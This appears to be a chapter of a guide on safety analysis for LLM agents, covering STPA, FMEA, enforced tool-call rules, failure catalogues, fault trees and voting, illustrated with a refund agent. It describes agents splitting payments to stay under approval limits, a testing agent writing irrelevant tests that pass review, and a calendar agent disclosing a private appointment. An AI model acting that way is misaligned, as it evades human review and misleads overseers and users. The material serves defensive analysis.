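An instruction to the model cannot guarantee a constraint such as "order details must go only to the buyer". *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn the results of an STPA into rules that software enforces on the agent's tool calls. Its example is an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools: `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`.

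A user enters an appointment for noon the next day to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and discloses the appointment. Notifying colleagues is part of the agent's job, and the disclosure involves no attacker or broken tool.

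Doshi and colleagues prefer a rule that always holds to a second model that reads each outgoing email, even if the rule means the agent can do less on its own. They object that the second model might not infer from an appointment's title that the matter is sensitive, and that it might block harmless emails. A determined attacker would also need to get past such a check only once.

Their version of STPA is shorter than the handbook's and does without the control diagram and the four tests. They list the people affected, what each of them values and the corresponding losses. The user values privacy and could lose it, while the other attendees value timely news and could receive it late. The analyst then identifies the behaviour that would cause each loss and decides which losses are important enough to address. For the calendar agent this gives two requirements:

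1. Notification emails contain only essential details of the event (time, location, title and description), and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it.
2. Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

No program can check whether an email is free of "private information", so Doshi and colleagues translate the requirements into rules that a program can check. The first requirement becomes a rule about where data may flow. Only people attending an event may see its details, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and an email must contain nothing that its recipient may not see. Users can confirm the privacy labels themselves. The second requirement becomes a rule that each `update_event` call must be directly followed by one `send_email` call to every attendee.

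The translated rule depends on who is attending an event, so no model has to judge from the title whether the event is sensitive. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so nothing about it may be sent to him. But the rule protects only what the labels cover. If the user had typed the reason for the move into the description of Bob's own meeting, the rule would allow Bob to see it.

### Four tiers of rules outside the model

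A rule can forbid a tool call, require it, allow it without confirmation, or refer it to a person. Doshi and colleagues give each kind of rule its own tier, and the refund agent could use the same four tiers.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: always refuse | Private data flowing into `send_email` | A refund that takes the total above the item's price |
| Mustlist: always require | One email to each attendee after a change | A notice to the customer after each refund |
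| Allowlist: proceed without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change | A refund of up to €500 to the account that paid |
| Confirmation: ask a person | Including private information in an email | A refund above €500 |

Developers can choose how strict to be. They could block every email that follows a `list_events` call, so that no calendar details can get into it. They could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. If they accept more risk, they could allow emails that follow an approved template. Asking a person about everything is a poor substitute, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them.

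Software separate from the agent would intercept each call and check it against the rules before the call runs. An ordinary permission covers one call in isolation, for example by allowing a login to send email, whereas these rules also depend on what the agent did earlier and where the data came from. Interception alone cannot enforce the mustlist, because blocking calls cannot make a model send an email. The software would have to send the email itself or keep the run from continuing until the agent sends it.

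The software also needs a way to tell which data is private. All tool results enter the same document, so in principle any of them can influence an email. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose an extension to the Model Context Protocol that would require every tool to carry labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether anyone has verified its output. A label of "unsure" could trigger a request for confirmation. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but somebody would have to certify the labels on tools from an open market.

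To see whether such rules could work, Doshi and colleagues modelled the system in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The model contains steps, tools and labelled messages. The condition `private_leak` becomes true when private data reaches a tool that should not receive it. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that makes the condition true. Three tools allow 243 sequences of five calls (3⁵), before counting the different contents of each call, so this search is better suited to a program than a person.

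Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an external email. With the rules it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. This demonstrates feasibility on a formal model, with no language model or real calendar. The result holds only for sequences within the set length and if the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would intercept real calls, or measured how often the rules would interrupt users. They also limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

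### Several agents

If the retailer later divides the work among several agents, the analyst gives each one its own place in the control structure and adds the messages that pass between them. Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six failure modes for groups of agents within one organisation and illustrate each with an invented case.

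| Failure mode | Invented case | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and three other agents buy, schedule and book transport accordingly | A sorting agent misreads the order total and the refund agent pays it |
| Communication failure | One agent calls a substation "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout | "Resolved" means approved to one agent and paid to another |
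| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same scheme | The refund agent and a checking agent accept the same forged receipt |
| Conformity bias | A panel of agents falls in with the first one's one-sided marketing plan | Three agents assessing a claim side with whichever answers first |
| Deficient theory of mind (failing to allow for what others know and do) | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250% and ends the surge | A service agent sends a voucher while the refund agent pays in full |
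| Mixed motives | An inventory agent splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to stay under a $10,000 approval limit | An agent scored on speed splits a €900 refund into two of €450 |

An FMEA could find the misread chart because that failure begins with one agent's mistake. The substation failure doesn't begin with a mistake by either agent. "Stable" was accurate in the engineering sense, and the announcement was reasonable given the word's everyday meaning. To find this failure, the analyst has to examine the message between the two agents and how the receiver will use it.

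The split refund gets past the retailer's existing rules because both payments are below €500, so the reviewer never sees them. In STPA terms, the agent issues a refund without review when refunds on the same order total more than €500. The remedy is to apply the limit to the total refunded on each order instead of to each payment, and to have the payment service calculate that total.

A control structure can only include the channels its author knows about. Suppose the retailer keeps its refund agent and its checking agent apart so that the checking agent judges each claim independently. If both agents can use the notes field in a customer's record, the checking agent can still see a note from the refund agent saying that the claim is genuine. An analyst who assumed the agents were isolated would draw no line between them, and so would never consider what one might pass to the other.

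Isolation between runs is therefore a constraint that someone has to test. The retailer can list every place where one run can write and another can read, then check whether text left there changes what the next run does.

### STPA and FMEA compared

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson developed the method, and the results of two independent studies are more mixed.

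Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, applying a different method to each of three systems (a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system). On average, STPA produced 44% of all the safety requirements found, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA took an average of 116 minutes and FMEA 94, so STPA produced about a third more requirements in about a quarter more time. The sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups nearly ran out of time and might have needed longer. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and trivial requirements counted as much as vital ones.

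In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), one researcher applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system that another had already analysed with STPA. The results were similar overall, but each method found hazards that the other missed. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or lost signals, and found all the hazards involving interaction between components that either method identified. Some of the differences may be due to the researchers rather than the methods.

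For the refund agent, FMEA is the more direct way to find an overlooked second item, an old policy page or a list price used by mistake. STPA is more likely to find the double refund across two runs, the split payment and the rejected transfer that nobody reports back, but it takes more work. The FMEA has 42 combinations to check (six steps times seven guide words). STPA starts with only 16 (four control actions times four tests), but if each combination yields two unsafe actions and each of those could have four kinds of cause, the analyst has 128 scenarios to consider.

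A language model could draft some of these, but the retailer would then be relying on another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards including a model call missing from the logs and a report sent out with unresolved validation errors.

STPA also has no step for estimating probabilities. The retailer can rank the losses and trace each scenario back to one of them, which orders the scenarios by severity but doesn't give an expected loss. Leveson and Thomas argue that a failure rate would mean little because software and people do not fail at random. That argument is weaker for a language model whose output varies between runs, because the retailer can repeat a test and count the failures. It applies better to the late order record, a design flaw that can cause a double refund whenever a customer writes again on the same day.

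Even then, the retailer can estimate how often those circumstances arise and add the scenario to its FMEA worksheet as a new row. No existing check would stop the second refund, so if one run in 500 pays one this way, the expected loss is 0.002 × €80 = €0.16 per run, more than the €0.12 for paying the wrong customer. To replace the assumed 1 in 500 with a real figure, the retailer would have to compare its message log with its payment records.

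## How complete the list is: evidence from recorded failures

An analyst can check that an FMEA covers all six of the refund agent's steps, or that an STPA covers all four control actions, but cannot check that the list of failures is complete, because some failures depend on circumstances nobody has thought of. Even Microsoft, whose red team attacks agents professionally, had to add seven categories to its list after a year of tests. The retailer can still compare its list with failures others have recorded, and estimate how often something outside the list will happen.

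### Three collections of failures

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published MAST, a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, in 2025. Experts read traces from these systems and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks (software packages for building agent systems), according to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

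*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these traces, in which several agents were building a file-transfer tool. A reviewing agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The testing agent instead added tests for an unrelated "square" function, and they passed the next review. The retailer's worksheet lists its checks only as ways to detect other failures. This trace is a reason to give each check its own row, with "tests the wrong thing" as a failure mode.

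Shah and colleagues studied faults in the ordinary software around the model. They selected 40 popular Python agent projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and collected closed issues (problem reports that developers have dealt with) and merged pull requests (code changes that a project has accepted). They used keywords and a language model to remove entries that did not concern faults, leaving 13,602. Two researchers then read a random sample of 385 and sorted them into 34 types of fault.

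The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch between the data format one part of a system produced and the format another part expected. Dependency drift, a change in outside software that the system relies on, was second at 21.9%. Neither is on the retailer's worksheet. Suppose the payment service starts reading amounts as cents instead of euros. The agent still sends "80" for the headphones, and the customer receives 80 cents. The guide word "less" covers this effect, but nobody had written down the cause. The check that compares the refund with the order total would miss the error, because both numbers are 80.

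Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had met. Others suggested adding failures of meaning and of coordination between agents. Both are hard to find in a repository, because it contains only faults that somebody noticed and then reported or fixed, and silent failures often go unnoticed. The sample also leans towards frameworks, which supplied 234 of the 385 faults, compared with 37 from finished applications like the refund agent. The sample can also miss rare faults. If 14 of the 13,602 entries concerned one type of fault, the chance that at least one of them is among the 385 is only about one in three.

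Pitre and colleagues generated the failures they studied by giving groups of three to seven agents 7,300 tasks from eight sets of test questions, on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. In most of the experiments, the agents first answered independently, then saw one another's answers and could revise their own, for up to five rounds. The groups got 3,543 tasks wrong, and 3,211 of those failed runs lasted more than one round. A language model summarised each of these runs and proposed labels, which the researchers merged into six broad categories and 26 specific labels.

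The two most common specific labels were keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction (62.1% of the failed runs) and agreeing too early (59.6%). Early agreement closely resembles the conformity bias that Reid and colleagues illustrated with an invented case, so at least one predicted failure occurs in practice. But Pitre and colleagues caution that their collection does not fully capture agents that work mainly through tools, files and memory. The refund agent works this way, and it has no other agent to agree with while it works alone.

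### How many traces it takes to find a known list

Pitre and colleagues also tested how quickly their labels appear. They drew random samples from the 3,211 failed runs and counted how many of the labels each sample contained, averaging over ten draws.

| Failed runs in the sample | Broad categories found | Specific labels found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80.8% |
| 200 | 100% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 95.4% |
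| 2,000 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% | 100% |

The last row has to be 100%, because the researchers found the 26 labels in those same 3,211 runs. A type of failure that never occurred in those runs doesn't lower any figure in the table, so the percentages measure how fast a sample recovers a known list, not what share of all possible failures the list covers. The result for the broad categories is even weaker evidence, because the researchers chose all six before they labelled anything.

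The slow rise in the last column is more useful to the retailer. Only 14 of the 3,211 runs contained a misread tool result, so a sample of 50 runs has about a 20% chance of including one. A team that reads 50 of its own failed runs will probably learn the main kinds of failure but miss several rare ones, which may be the most expensive.

In a better test of completeness, three annotators who had not seen the list each read 200 failed runs and described in their own words what had gone wrong. The researchers could match 93.4% of the errors the annotators described to a specific label and 98.1% to a broad category. So about one error in fifteen had no specific label, even though the runs came from the same experiments that produced the list.

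### Two estimates of what is missing

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 300 requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, and it would be lower at any higher rate. The retailer can therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%, which would still mean 100 failures in 10,000 refunds. For *n* runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is why supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 required 3,000 clean runs.

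The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the retailer used 30 different requests and ran each one ten times, the ten runs of a request may well succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the retailer has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises to about 10%. The calculation also assumes the test requests resemble what customers will send, including long, angry and dishonest messages.

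The retailer must also notice every failure. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, built a test suite from 12 multi-agent systems and found that 75.17% of the failures were silent. If the same share held for refunds and the retailer counted only runs that ended in an error, 300 runs without an error would limit the rate of visible failures to 1%, but the rate of all failures only to about 4%.

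The second estimate concerns failures of a kind that nobody has recorded yet. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new type. If *N* is the number of recorded failures and *N₁* is the number of types recorded exactly once, then

*P(next failure is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁ / N*

If the retailer has 200 recorded failures and six of them are the only example of their type, the estimated chance that the next failure is of an unseen type is 6/200 = 3%. This works because, if each record in turn were treated as the new failure, six of the 200 would be of a type missing from the other 199. If the agent fails in 2% of runs, the next 10,000 runs should produce about 200 failures, around six of them of unseen types.

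Six is a small count that could easily have been three or ten, which would give 1.5% or 5%. The estimate also depends on how finely the retailer sorts its failures. If it files every incorrect payment under "wrong amount", most of the single examples disappear and the estimate falls towards zero, although the agent is no safer. The failures must also be independent, so 40 failures from one evening's payment outage should not count as 40 records. The estimate covers only how often unseen types will occur, not how serious they will be, so the six surprises could be badly worded emails or payments to strangers.

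Both estimates assume that future runs come from the same system as past ones, and a model update breaks this assumption. Ma and colleagues found that each model had its own typical failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, mostly gave answers with too little detail. They also found that a stronger model did not reliably make their systems more accurate. After an update, a type of failure that occurred once in 200 runs may become common. The old failures are still good test cases, but the retailer has to restart both counts.

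### Finding the step that caused a failure

A recorded failure improves the list only if someone can work out its cause. Suppose the agent refuses a valid refund after reading an old policy page. One person might blame the page, another the lookup, and a third the lack of any check on the page's date. A common approach is to look for the decisive step, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. To test a candidate, the retailer would have to correct that step and rerun the rest several times, because the model's output varies.

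The Who&When dataset identifies the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, so it can be used to test whether a language model can find them from the trace alone. Pitre and colleagues count 184 annotations from 127 agent systems in the dataset. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) report in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that even strong language models struggled to find either the agent or the step from raw logs.

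The most obvious error is often only a symptom. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose faults in company computer systems, and gives the example of a flash sale. Extra traffic passes from the shop's website through two other services to a database, which runs out of memory. The database has the clearest error message, so an agent may stop there and recommend a restart. The memory would soon fill up again, because a restart would not reduce the traffic coming from the website.

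Jha and colleagues had agents diagnose 35 such incidents three times each and scored the diagnoses with F1, which penalises both missed and false causes and has a maximum of 100. They counted only the causes an agent named in at least two of its three runs. GPT-5.1 scored 8.6 when it searched freely. It scored 86.1 when an ordinary program chose which component to examine next, had the model judge one component at a time, and revisited earlier judgements when new evidence turned up. With the same change, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 74.3 to 92.1.

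The improvement depended on the program. When Jha and colleagues instead wrote the procedure into the agent's instructions, GPT-5.1 found only 2.9% of the true causes in most of its runs, and the two other models tested found none. The retailer could try using a program to take the model through the six steps on its own traces. But Jha and colleagues tested this design on computer incidents, with logs and a map of the services, so the scores may not carry over to agent traces.

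Judge models also have trouble naming the kind of failure. Liu and colleagues gave two models 851 MAST traces and asked which of the 14 modes each trace contained. They averaged F1 over the modes, so rare modes counted as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The cheaper model, gpt-mini, scored 0.173, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.372. Some of the disagreement may come from the reference labels, since MAST itself used a judge model to label many traces.

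A model used as a judge may give inconsistent answers. Pitre and colleagues had a model check 304 debates twice for early agreement, using nearly identical definitions, and its two answers matched in 81.2% of the debates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

Judges do better with more structure. Liu and colleagues told theirs how the agents in each system exchanged information and which failures were typical of that arrangement. This raised gpt-mini's score to 0.350 and GPT-5.4's to 0.399. Pitre and colleagues had their model summarise the evidence in each trace before labelling it, and its labels matched the human annotators' agreed labels with an F1 of 0.84. That F1 gives common labels more weight, so it is not comparable with Liu and colleagues' scores.

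A correct label still may not identify the cause, because successful runs contain errors too. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successes and failures, so finding one in a failed run does little to explain the failure. A wrong interpretation that persisted despite correction is a more likely cause, since it appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the model labelling the runs was told when a run had failed but not when one had succeeded.

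### Deriving the list from a system's own traces

A judge that can only choose among MAST's 14 failure modes cannot report any other kind of failure. Cemri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MAST, argue that no general catalogue can anticipate the failures that come from one system's tools, roles and subject matter. Their method, AdaMAST, derives a separate list for each system from its traces.

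A language model first reads the traces to learn what the system does, which roles its agents have and what tends to go wrong. It then proposes failure codes, each with a name, a definition and the evidence that would support it. Finally it removes duplicates and codes that the traces do not support. It sorts the codes by what someone would have to repair:

- **System-level codes** call for a change to the software around the agents. For the refund agent, one might be "repeats a payment after a timeout".
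- **Role-specific codes** call for a change to one agent's job. The refund agent works alone, so it might have none.
- **Domain-specific codes** call for knowledge of the subject, as in "refunds the list price of a sale item".

Four model annotators then label traces not used to create the list, five at a time. AdaMAST accepts the list once their average kappa reaches 0.75 and the codes cover enough of the errors. Otherwise it merges, adds or renames codes and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues point out that this shows only that annotators can apply the codes consistently. Four models could agree on a wrong code, especially if they share a weakness.

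AdaMAST's codes were also checked against failure labels that human experts had given to a separate set of traces called TRAIL. Annotators using AdaMAST's codes agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for annotators using the list that TRAIL's creators had written by hand. Lists for six different domains had little in common, with any two sharing on average only 14% of their combined codes. Differences in wording could explain some of this, but the low overlap suggests that a list made for a coding agent would miss much of what goes wrong in an agent that handles refunds.

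A tailored list does not always help much more than a general one. The coding agent SWE-agent solved 60% of its test problems when it reviewed its work in free text, 68% when it used MAST's modes and 70% when it used AdaMAST's codes. Most of the gain came from having a list at all, so a retailer with few traces could reasonably start with MAST.

AdaMAST can propose a failure before seeing an example, but it keeps the failure's code only if the traces contain evidence of it. A list derived from 200 runs would probably leave out the payment to the wrong customer, so the worksheet has to keep that row even if no one has seen it happen.

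### Letting a model draft the hazard analysis

Traces are available only after the agent has run, so for a first list the retailer could ask a language model to draft the analysis from a description of the system. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* does this for STPA. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates an empty entry for each control action under each of the four tests, and the model must either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore cannot accidentally skip any of the retailer's 16 entries.

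In one study, models from five companies analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. When four of the models repeated the analysis with different random settings, their counts usually varied by no more than 12%. So a model can produce nearly the same number of entries each time and still leave out most of what another model would list. The study did not have experts judge how many of the 183 were real hazards or what all five models had missed, so the counts show only how long the lists were. Newer models may also be more thorough.

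The tool was also given a description of itself, with 29 safety principles to look for. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 26 of them, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered 15. Like the saturation figures, this result measures only how much of a known list the models recover. The scoring was also crude, because a program searched the text for keywords. In an early run, the tool seemed to find more of the hazards specific to AI tools when the written principles were stricter, but the effect disappeared in a repeat test under fixed settings. The weaker pair covered six of the eight relevant principles when given no principles and three when given the full set.

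To test the principles, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfident verdicts. Adding 21 of the principles to the tool's instructions raised the share of fully safe results from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

Comparing two models' drafts can reveal gaps in either, provided that entries describing the same hazard in different words are matched. The tool at first matched entries by identifier, so it reported total disagreement between models that had only used different names. Matching by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than matching by shared words.

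The retailer should also read the entries marked "not applicable". When one model's replies broke off, the tool entered "not applicable" in eight places and recorded the problem in its log. Someone who reads only the finished table could mistake those entries for findings that no hazard exists.

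## From single failures to the chance that a whole run fails

A worksheet gives each failure its own row, but the retailer also needs to know how often a whole refund goes wrong. Suppose a run succeeds only if every step succeeds, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. If step *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chances of success multiply:

*P(run succeeds) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

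Reliability engineers call this a series system. If each of the six refund steps works 98% of the time, the whole run succeeds 0.98⁶ ≈ 88.6% of the time, so about one refund in nine fails. Making one step perfect raises the success rate only to 90.4%. For 99% of runs to succeed, each step would have to work about 99.83% of the time. Longer tasks fail more often. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete only 36.6% of 100-step tasks.

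Checks between the steps reduce silent failures. If a check catches 60% of the errors at each step, 2% × 0.4 = 0.8% of steps still have an uncaught error. If the checks also correct the errors they catch, 1 − 0.992⁶ ≈ 4.7% of runs fail. If they can only stop the run, about 7.0% of runs stop and wait for a person, and 4.4% fail silently.

### What the multiplication assumes

The formula treats the steps as independent, but a long and confusing message could cause errors at several of them. Only 2% of runs would fail if all the errors fell in the same runs, and 12% would fail if no run had more than one error. The formula's result of 11.4% is close to this worst case, so assuming independence usually overstates the risk for steps in series. For backups, it usually understates the risk, as the section on voting below explains.

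An assessor can avoid assuming that steps fail independently by using the worst case, but the result is often useless. If four steps each work 75% of the time, each could fail in a different quarter of the runs. Every run would then fail, so the guaranteed success rate is zero. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents unless there is evidence that they fail independently. They prefer to measure how often the parts fail together.

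The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. But an agent that fetches the wrong order at step 2 may notice the unfamiliar name and search again, in which case the error does no harm. Finally, the formula counts a badly worded email and a payment to a stranger as equal failures. The retailer can instead use a fault tree to calculate the chance of each serious outcome separately.

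### Fault trees

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An "or" gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough. An "and" gate means that all of them must occur. For independent causes A and B,

*P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)*

*P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B))*

When both probabilities are small, the second result is close to their sum. The series formula is one large "or" gate over the six steps.

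For the event "money reaches the wrong customer", the retailer can take most of the numbers it needs from the FMEA worksheet. The retailer also assumes that the agent fetches the wrong order in 1 run in 500.

- Money reaches the wrong customer: 0.0004 **or** 0.0003, about 0.0007
  - The agent fetches the wrong order (0.002) **and** the email check misses it (0.2): 0.0004
  - Account details carry over from an earlier case (0.001) **and** the name check misses them (0.3): 0.0003

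The name check does not make the first branch less likely, because it would compare two names from the same wrong order. The probability of that branch therefore stays at 0.0004 instead of falling to 0.0004 × 0.3 = 0.00012. The worksheet row for wrong payments covered only the second branch and gave an expected loss of €0.12 per run. Including both branches raises it to 0.0007 × €400 = €0.28.

Existing software can build fault trees from a system's design, but it needs a failure probability for every part. Makers of valves and relays publish these figures in data sheets, but agents have no data sheets. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tests to estimate a range of failure probabilities for each agent and carries that range through the calculation. The retailer could do the same for the 1 in 500, which is only a guess. If the true rate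 is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, the total is between 0.0005 and 0.0013.

### Voting, and what a shared cause does to it

An "and" gate makes redundancy attractive, because several things must fail at once. Suppose the retailer has three runs decide independently whether a claim is valid and goes with the majority. Each run is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two runs are wrong or all three are:

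*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028*

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. But now suppose a shared cause, such as an out-of-date policy page, makes all three runs wrong in 3% of cases. In the remaining cases each run is wrong 7% of the time, so a single run is still wrong about 10% of the time overall. The majority is now wrong in

*0.03 + 0.97 × (3 × 0.07² × 0.93 + 0.07³) ≈ 0.044*

or 4.4% of cases. Adding more runs hardly helps, because they all read the same page.

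| Runs voting | Wrong majority if independent | Wrong majority with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.0% |

In real agents, the shared cause is often the language model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored them with fixed rules instead of a judge model. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Two independent agents that each failed 10% of the time would both fail on about 5% of such tasks.

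Some of those joint failures may be errors that the first agent passed to the second, since the agents were handing off work rather than voting. But errors can pass between different models too, and using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no further difference. So a retailer that wants independent votes or an independent checker should at least use different models, but it can't assume their errors will be independent.

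Tunctürk and colleagues tested majority voting on a task with known answers. Three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. On the seven substances with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. The majority vote was wrong once in 70 runs. Nine substances are too few to establish whether voting or GPT-5-mini alone is more reliable, but the result suggests that two weak models can outvote a strong one.

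The software that combines the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability *v* and the majority is wrong with probability *m*, the total chance of failure is *v + (1 − v)m*. A 1% failure rate would raise the retailer's 2.8% to 3.8%, and adding runs could never bring the total below 1%. In the chemical task, Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a 5% failure rate would remove most of voting's advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

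Voting also suits some steps better than others. Three runs can each decide whether a claim is valid, but only one of them should issue the refund.

### The claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel and colleagues, who work at the software company Lyzr, make a much stronger claim for voting. Their system divides a task into small actions, has several models perform each one, groups answers with the same meaning and picks the largest group. They report that cheap models with a 5% error rate, combined this way, make 3.4 errors per million actions. That rate matches the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing and is 14,700 times lower than the rate for one such model alone.

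The paper presents this figure as the result of an evaluation on financial documents, customer support and contracts. But its appendix derives the figure from the formula for independent votes, and the paper doesn't say how many actions were tested. To support 3.4 errors per million with 95% confidence, the company would need to test about 880,000 actions without an error. The arithmetic is also wrong, because the formula gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 models with a 5% error rate. Thirteen is the smallest odd number of models that meets the 3.4 standard, so the paper seems to have reported the standard as its result.

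A more serious problem is the assumption of independence. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Their own formula for correlated errors treats a share *ρ* of cases as ones in which all the models are right or wrong together:

*error rate = (1 − ρ) × (rate if independent) + ρ × (rate of one model)*

With *ρ* = 0.08, this gives 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. The paper says 11 models could meet the standard even with a correlation of 0.99. By the same formula, even 13 models would meet it only if the correlation stayed below about 0.00005.

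The voting procedure starts with five answers and asks for more only if the largest group has less than 60% of them. Three wrong answers that agree make up exactly 60%, so the system accepts them without consulting the other eight models. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, that happens about 1,160 times per million. The case studies describe 3–2 and even 4–1 votes triggering more answers, which contradicts the published rule.

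An error rate of 0.4% would still be a twelvefold improvement on 5%. Voting may therefore be well worth its cost, but the retailer shouldn't use 3.4 per million in its fault tree.

### Does the failure rate stay constant over a long task?

The series formula needs an error rate for each step, which is hard to define when an agent works for hours on an open-ended task. The research organisation METR instead measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

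Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task,

*P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)*

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

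The data fit a constant failure rate only approximately. A constant rate would make a model's 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons. The gap was wider for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

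In February 2026 Ord withdrew the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded by an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

*P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)*

*λ* sets the time scale. When *k* = 1 the failure rate is constant, and when *k* is below 1 it seems to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, which implies an 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be about 44 minutes, still well above 27 minutes. Ord was puzzled that the model's estimated *k* was no lower than other agents', and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy to explain the gap.

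A falling failure rate would suggest that an agent becomes safer once it has made a good start. Another possible explanation, which Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper, is that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on every task. Across the whole set, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes and its 50% horizon about 294 minutes. The ratio is again 0.15, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and continues to succeed on the easy ones.

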